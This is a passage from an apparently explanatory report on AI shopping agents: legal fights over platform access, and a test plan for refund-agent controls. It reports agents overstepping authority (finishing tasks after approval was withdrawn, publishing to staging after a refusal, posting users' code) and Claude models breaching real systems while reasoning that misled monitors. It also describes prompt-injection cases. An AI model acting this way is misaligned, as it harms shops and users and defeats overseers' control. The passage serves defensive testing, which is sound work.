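This follows the ordinary law of agency, under which people can appoint others to act for them. Wu also relies on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a police sergeant who searched a licence plate database for payment. Department policy forbade such searches, but the sergeant was entitled to use the database, so the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Wu argues that Amazon's objection is similar, because the customer may enter her account and Amazon objects only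 to the software she uses to do so. The precedent doesn't settle the matter, because the Court left open whether limits in contracts or policies can also determine whether access is authorised.

Wu's test is closer to what a platform cares about than a test based on where the browser runs. But it would be hard to apply when a request arrives. A shop, for example, may receive an order for a kettle without the instruction that led to it. Wu replies that a platform can examine the requests it receives and obtain the remaining information through litigation. That information could help a judge a year later, but it would come too late for the shop's server, which has to accept or reject the order when it arrives.

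Prompt injection is also an awkward case for this test. If hidden text on a product page leads the assistant to order ten kettles, the assistant is no longer doing what the customer asked, but it isn't serving the developer's interests either. Under Wu's rule, the access would still count as authorised unless the platform could connect it to the developer's aims. This seems right for a law against hacking, since nobody at the developer broke in, but the rule doesn't determine who pays for the kettles.

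Civil liberties groups worried about how broadly Amazon's interpretation would apply. The digital rights group EFF told the court that Perplexity itself does not access Amazon's computers. Reporters and researchers also use software to collect information from websites. The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned in a joint brief that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalism and research in the public interest (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

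Perplexity's argument is mainly about competition. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and Perplexity said in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier. The appeals court also gave weight to customers' choices, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

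Amazon also uses an agent on other retailers' sites, where its "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases. Wu cites a January report that some brands were upset that the feature included their products without permission. If one of those retailers sued, Amazon would be in Perplexity's position.

### Arguments for a right to refuse

Amazon's main argument is security. In its letter of October 2025, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories, while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It added that Perplexity made security risks harder to manage by hiding the agent from Amazon's systems. Perplexity says that passwords stay on the customer's device, but a website cannot easily check this. Even if they do, prompt injection could still lead the agent to misuse the customer's account. This danger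 is real, although Amazon did not show the court that Comet had caused such harm.

To prevent fraud, a shop may treat purchases that seem automated as a sign that a thief is using a stolen account. A legitimate agent that poses as Chrome could be flagged for the same reason, and if the shop loosened its checks to let such agents through, thieves would benefit too.

Platforms also have to deal with agents' mistakes. If the assistant orders ten kettles instead of one, the shop pays to ship them, and probably to take nine back. Wu notes that agency law divides responsibility between the user and the developer, but the shop may have refunded the customer long before anyone settles that. The shop may also be unable to find out what went wrong, because its log would record only that someone using the customer's account ordered ten kettles. HaystackID points out that much of the record of what a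 user asked and what the agent did can be stored on the developer's servers.

Amazon's remaining reasons are commercial. It has invested in pages that tailor products to each customer, and it complains that agents bypass them. Its letter also said that Comet doesn't offer to add products to an existing delivery. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson, quoted by Constantin, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part.

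An agent could address most of the security concerns by identifying itself and accepting limits on what it does. This wouldn't address the commercial concerns, which apply equally to an agent that is honest and makes no mistakes. When a platform gives both kinds of reason, a useful question is whether it would admit an agent that had fixed every security problem. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, describes the same difficulty in his comments published with McCarthy's article. He writes that website operators need the power to refuse to fend off attacks, but that they will claim more of it than they should.

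#### Refusing by contract

Amazon has continued to refuse agents since the August ruling. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a message that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage but can't see them.

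Terms of service bind the customer, so a platform may have to act against its own customers to enforce them. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers whose use of agents breaches them, although Wu found no evidence in the court record that it had done this to anyone using Comet. HaystackID cites Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt, who expects frustrated platforms to send demands to users, much as the recording industry once pursued its own customers. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) raised the questions of whether such terms should override a user's decision to authorise an agent, and whether they are enforceable at all in this setting.

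### When competition law requires access

Even a valid contract term can break competition law if a powerful company uses it to shut out rivals. In the leading case, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses, and regulators feared the change would keep other companies' AI assistants off the service, leaving only Meta's own. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommissionen pålægger Meta at åbne for konkurrerende AI-assistenter* (2026). Meta then offered access for a fee, which the Commission considered too high for rivals to sustain.

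On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI chatbots. Meta had five working days to comply with the order, an emergency measure of a kind the Commission had last used in 2019 (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, which has no deadline (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal, arguing that some of the world's largest companies would get for free a service that European businesses pay for.

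The Commission has since published the full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified keeping rivals out, along with the claims that assistants didn't need WhatsApp and that the fees had restored meaningful access. A regulator can therefore test a platform's technical justification for a refusal, which a rejected developer usually can't do alone. Euronews' *UK launches investigation into Meta’s AI dominance on WhatsApp* (2026) reported on 9 December that the UK has begun its own inquiry.

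These proceedings don't establish that users may send agents wherever they have an account. The assistants in the WhatsApp case are services that people message through WhatsApp, not agents that log in as the user. EU law on abuse of market power applies only to dominant companies, so it wouldn't force a small shop to admit agents. The law could matter a lot for phones, where the maker of the operating system can decide which assistants may read the screen or act inside other apps.

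### What an operator can do

A small shop in the United States can forbid agents in its terms and block those it detects, but it probably shouldn't rely on either. Amazon has far more engineers, and by its own account its first barrier against Comet lasted less than a day. Refusing agents would also turn away customers.

The shop could instead require agents to identify themselves, for example with the signed requests described earlier. Developers need a reason to comply, because if the shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, they will disguise their agents as ordinary Chrome browsers. The shop might let identified agents load more pages per minute and give their developers a contact for reporting problems.

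Some agents will hide that they are agents anyway, and an assistant in the customer's browser can send the same requests she would. The shop should therefore attach its most important limits to the account, whoever seems to be using it. For instance, any order above $200 or to a new address could wait until the customer confirms it on her phone. This also protects her against a thief who has her password. The confirmation step fails if the assistant can read the message and reply to it, so the message should go somewhere the assistant can't reach.

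An official interface for agents gives a merchant more control than its website does. Wu lists several recent examples. Shopify's Agentic Storefronts let agents find products and check out through Shopify's own systems. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets a merchant sell through an agent while remaining the official seller. Payment networks are also starting to verify that the customer has authorised the agent, so they don't have to turn agents away.

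Through such an interface, the customer's agent might send this:

```
place_order(item="kettle", quantity=1, max_price=60,
            address="saved_home", approved_by=customer_token)
```

The shop can check the quantity, price and address before accepting the order, which is much harder to do with a series of clicks. If the token records that the customer approved one kettle, a request for ten fails. The shop would also have its own record of what the customer approved, without asking the agent's developer.

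The interface has to be good enough for agents to use. If it offers fewer products or higher prices than the website, an agent looking for the best deal will go back to the website.

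## Testing whether the controls hold

The shop now has refund limits, a firewall, short-lived tokens and a rule that sends large refunds to a manager. Each may work when its developer tries it alone, but the owner needs to know whether the shop can still pay out money against its rules when all the controls run together. The owner can test this on a copy of the shop's systems that uses the payment company's test account. The tests should run before the agent handles real complaints, and again whenever a tool, the policy or the model changes.

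### A test plan for refunds

The tester starts by listing every way the agent could cause money to leave, including the ways nobody intended:

| Route | What should stop a $600 refund |
|---|---|
| The refund tool | The check in the custodian that holds the payment key |
| A direct connection from the agent's machine to the payment company | The firewall |
| The payment company's website, opened in a browser | The firewall, and the lack of a saved login |
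| The store-credit tool | A check against the same limits as refunds |
| A request to the payment agent | The payment agent's own check against the original grant |

The tester should next confirm that each route passes through an enforcement point. A script should try each route from the agent's machine with the agent's credentials, because a model might decline to try and leave a gap undiscovered. Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed tool call in the framework audit for a similar reason. Silverlock recommends that the harness and the network fail independently where possible, so the tester should also disable each in turn and check what the other still blocks.

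Permitted actions matter as much as forbidden ones, so the tester then tries both, with values on both sides of every limit. These include refunds of $200 and $200.01, refunds to the right card and to a different one, and two simultaneous refunds that together exceed the daily limit. A test that tried only $50 and $5,000 would miss the error in AWS's example rule, which wrongly blocked a refund of exactly $500.

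#### Withdrawing a grant mid-task

A manager might approve a $350 refund, then change her mind after the agent has read the approval and prepared the request. A tester should withdraw the approval at that point. The refund should fail whether or not anyone tells the agent about the withdrawal.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models on 18 tasks in which an approval or another relevant fact could change. The prompt stated the authorisation rule. When the agent received timely notice of a change, the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised effects, and the Qwen and Gemma models avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly finished the task without authority, even where the agent could have discovered the change by looking. Tests of the control should therefore leave out the notice, because results with a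 notice mostly reflect the model.

In the same study, agents fixed bugs and published the code. A publishing service that checked only whether the files had changed went ahead with all 12 production releases whose approval had been withdrawn, and the code passed its tests each time. A service that rechecked approval when publishing released none of them. In 11 of 12 cases where approval was withdrawn silently, the agents then published to a staging area for which they had separate permission, so work could continue after the refusal.

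One of Santos-Grueiro's cases is easy to miss. For example, Ana approves a shop refund, and the bank then updates the payment record. Ben approves the refund based on the new record but later withdraws his approval. The only live approval is now Ana's, which is based on the old record. A service that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that matches the current record will find Ana's for the first check and Ben's for the second, and will pay the refund. It should require a single approval that meets both conditions.

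The tester should also change the request after approval. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 fixed security advisories from three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts it was based on had changed. Surapani and colleagues propose another test, in which the agent keeps a copy of its credentials and tries them again after they are revoked.

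#### Breaking the decision point

Finally, the tester stops the decision point, makes it answer too slowly, makes it return nonsense, and disconnects it from the day's refund total. No refund should go out in any of these cases, and the harness should not reuse a stored answer. When the decision point restarts, waiting requests need a fresh check.

Ordinary test runs may never reach the code that handles checks the system cannot evaluate. Shavit's audit of tool calls can be set either to let a call through or to treat the condition as failed when it cannot evaluate a condition on the call's arguments. All 340 generated conditions worked in the experiments, so the setting did not affect the results. An earlier version of the condition language had silently discarded about a quarter of those conditions.

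### Four measures

| Measure | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| Attempted unauthorised actions | Runs in which the agent proposed something outside its grant |
| Completed unauthorised actions | Runs in which such an action took effect |
| Harmless actions refused | Permitted actions that a control blocked |
| Tasks completed | Runs in which the customer's problem was solved |

Suppose the shop sends its agent 200 emails that contain attacks. The agent proposes a bad refund in 40 runs, and two of those refunds go through. The attempt rate is 20%, the completion rate is 1%, and the controls stopped 38 of the 40. If a newer model proposes only two bad refunds and both go through, the completion rate is still 1%, but the controls stopped neither. Publications often report a single "attack success rate", which may mean the attempt rate or the completion rate. In Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark,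 it means the attempt rate.

The rate of wrongful refusals also depends on whether the shop counts calls or complaints. If a control wrongly refuses 2% of permitted calls and handling a complaint takes five calls, about 10% of complaints will involve at least one wrongful refusal, assuming the errors are independent. The shop should count complaints, since customers notice those.

None of the four is informative alone. *SecOPD* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, notes that the user's task and the attacker's can both succeed in the same run. Both can also fail. CaMeL is the system that keeps its planner away from untrusted data, and *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, cites a test of it in which no attacks succeeded and the agent completed no tasks.

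Live runs are also better evidence than replays of old logs, because a live agent may look for another way to carry out an attack after the audit withholds a call. Shavit's replayed results assume that the agent gives up on the attack at that point.

### What the agent did and what it could have done

Suppose the agent handles 100 test complaints and issues 30 refunds, all correct. It would score extremely well on all four measures, but the shop would still be exposed because the agent's token could be used to refund any of its 12,000 orders.

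Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to examine both the agent's observed behaviour and the unauthorised effects that its permissions still allow. Watching the agent shows how it behaves in the situations tested. To find out what its permissions allow, the tester has to use the agent's credentials directly, without the agent. This involves reading the token's scopes, trying operations the task doesn't need, and comparing those that succeed with the written policy. These checks are a practical way to look for violations of their containment condition, under which the controls may allow only what the policy permits.

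The second kind of test also often takes less time and compute. A model might misuse an excessive permission only once in ten thousand runs, but a script can detect the permission in a few seconds.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the defences described earlier were tested on AgentDojo, which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. It measures how often the user's task succeeds with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs, according to *SecOPD*. Of these, 560 involve office work and only 144 involve banking, so it helps to look at the banking results separately when payments are the main concern. The version also matters, since Shavit's figures come from logs with 629 attacked runs rather than 949.

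*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises AgentDojo and similar benchmarks because an agent can usually work out its next action from the user's request alone. This criticism is too broad, because some AgentDojo tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, do depend on what the agent reads. The paper also objects to yes-or-no scoring based on matching text or the environment's final state, because such scoring can miss partial damage.

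AgentDyn goes further in this direction and includes some legitimate third-party instructions. *StepGuard* (2026), which tested a guard model on AgentDyn, reports that the benchmark's workflows are also longer and require the agent to replan. AgentDyn is small, with 60 user tasks combined into 560 attack cases. *AutoDojo* classes only 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request, and the other 42 are more like a support desk's work.

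These benchmarks focus on attackers. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, which is built from 44 documented cases. It tests whether agents stay within what the user asked for, regardless of whether any harm follows. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's code to the forum from the user's account.

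The benchmark's test environment deliberately lets agents take forbidden actions, so its results describe models without controls. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. Giving the models more time to reason hardly changed that rate. Ordinary pressures caused more violations than malicious injections did (23.5% against 17.6%), so a team that tests only with attacks will miss many of the ways its agent can overstep. Violations were less common when agents consulted the user before finishing (14.0% of runs against 21.6%), though this is a correlation and those runs may have differed in other ways.

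Each task lists the actions that count as violations, so an agent that exceeds its permissions in an unlisted way is scored as having committed no violations. The simulated user also never gives the agent more permissions during a run.

A more general gap is testing how agents handle changing grants and alternative plans. The assistant described earlier, for example, could prepare a report locally or send a broader dataset to an outside service. If both reports are good and no attacker succeeds, AgentDojo gives both plans the same score. ToolPrivBench, which Zhou and Zhang also discuss, comes closer to distinguishing them because it checks whether agents choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Zhou and Zhang propose pairing each task with an explicit grant and separate rules for judging the recorded effects, so that any authorised plan can pass. The test environment would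 then change the grant, delay a response or run two requests at once. This is still a proposal, but the shop can do a small version with last month's complaints.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. If a model resists every attack, as in Shavit's live trial, the control goes untested. Scripted bad calls avoid this problem because they don't depend on fooling the model.

### What zero failures can show

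Suppose a control passes all *n* of its trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

ScopeGate's tests, with no failures in 48, 29 and 10 trials, give these bounds:

| Trials without a failure | What a failure would have been | 95% upper bound |
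|---|---|---|
| 48 | A fixed attack that got through | 6% |
| 29 | An adaptive attack that got through | 10% |
| 10 | A harmless call wrongly refused | 26% |

For more than about 30 trials, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. The shop would need 299 trials without a failure to get it below 1%, and about 3,000 to get it below 0.1%. The ten trials in the last row can't rule out that the control refuses a quarter of honest refunds, which would make it useless.

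Even these bounds are too optimistic, because the trials were not independent. Several of the 48 cases are variants of one trick, such as disguising a name with unusual characters, and a check that handles one will probably handle the others. The 29 attempts came from a single run in which the attacking model learned from each refusal. If the shop tests ten complaints in ten wordings each, it has 100 trials and a bound of about 3%. But if the wording makes no difference, it has tested only ten cases, and the bound is 26%. Shavit accounts for this by resampling whole tasks, rather than individual runs, when calculating intervals.

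The trials must also cover the cases that matter. The formula assumes a random sample, but nobody drew the 48 cases at random from the emails the shop will receive. Attackers don't choose their inputs at random either. If one input in a million gets a refund approved, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. For a short set of fixed rules like ScopeGate's, reading the code may be better evidence than another thousand trials. Nobody can find a classifier's errors by reading it, so the shop has little choice but to run many trials and keep other limits in place.

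### A log that doesn't rely on the model

To count completed actions, the tester needs a record of what happened. The agent's own summary isn't reliable enough, because the email that misled the agent can also make its summary wrong. In Silverlock's design, the log comes from the components that issue credentials, decide on requests and enforce the decisions, and the model's account can only supplement it.

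An entry for a large refund might hold this:

```
Entry      20418, 14:02:11, with the hash of entry 20417
Task       Complaint about order 4502
Authority  Manager R. Ortiz; acting: support agent, copy 3
Request    issue_refund: order 4502, $350, card ending 5518
Sources    Card and price from order record; reason from email
Approval   A-77, not used before
Decision   Allow, policy version 12, made by the custodian
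Outcome    Paid, with the payment company's reference
```

Silverlock's fields show who acted, on whose authority, what the agent requested and what it actually reached. They also separate reading from changing, since reading 10,000 records poses a different problem from altering them. Shah and Kathrotia add the sources of each input, the number of times the agent has used an approval, and the hash of the previous entry. If somebody alters entry 20417, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 20418. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the shop should keep the log where the agent can't write to it and regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the business.

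The extra fields are worth having. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests with planted faults, the full record identified the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of cases. Without the links between inputs and outputs, this fell to 48.3%. A common tracing format produced false alarms on 35% of normal runs because it had no lasting approval records to distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones. The entries averaged 524 bytes, so storage is rarely a reason to leave fields out. Privacy may be a reason, and Silverlock notes that a useful log doesn't need full copies of prompts and replies.

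A log can't record traffic that bypasses the components that write it. The shop can look for such gaps by comparing the log with the payment company's statement. A refund that appears only on the statement went through a route that nobody had listed.

### The boundary nobody tested

An untested boundary can let an agent reach systems it is not authorised to access, as Anthropic found in 2026. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident and examined the first three in more depth.

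The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the test environments. Neither company had validated every path to the internet beforehand, and nobody was watching the logs in real time. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the information they had to find.

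Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have obtained internet access, and found six that led to a break-in. Someone who watched a few hundred of those runs would probably have seen nothing wrong, though not all of them necessarily had an open connection. But trying to connect to an outside address from inside the environment would have exposed the open path immediately.

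The incidents also show why investigators shouldn't rely on a model's account. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It based this largely on their written reasoning, and in September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When its researchers edited the record of the most serious incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real.

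Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the models, which discounted inconvenient evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to:

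- verify the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access;
- confirm that the task has a solution within its limits, because agents look elsewhere when it doesn't;
- state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment;
- monitor each run live, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

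Some of these measures work without sealing the network, which matters because some tests need a connection. In a separate incident that summer, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions there. Checking for an open network path would only have found the access the testers intended to give, so they needed limits on what the model could do with it.

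The shop could make the same mistake with its test copy. If somebody leaves the live payment key in its configuration, every test refund will move real money. Before each round of tests, a script should confirm that the copy can't reach the live account.

### A reviewer's checklist

- Ask for the list of routes by which money or data can leave. Pick one that isn't on it and try it.
- Use the agent's credentials without the agent, and note everything they open that the task doesn't need.
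- Try one forbidden and one permitted action on either side of each limit.
- Withdraw an approval just before an action takes effect, without telling the agent.
- Switch off the decision point and confirm that actions stop.
- Ask for all four measures, with the number of separate cases behind each percentage.
- Choose a completed refund from the payment company's statement and trace it through the log to the person whose authority the agent used.
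- Find out who last checked that the test environment was isolated, when, and how.
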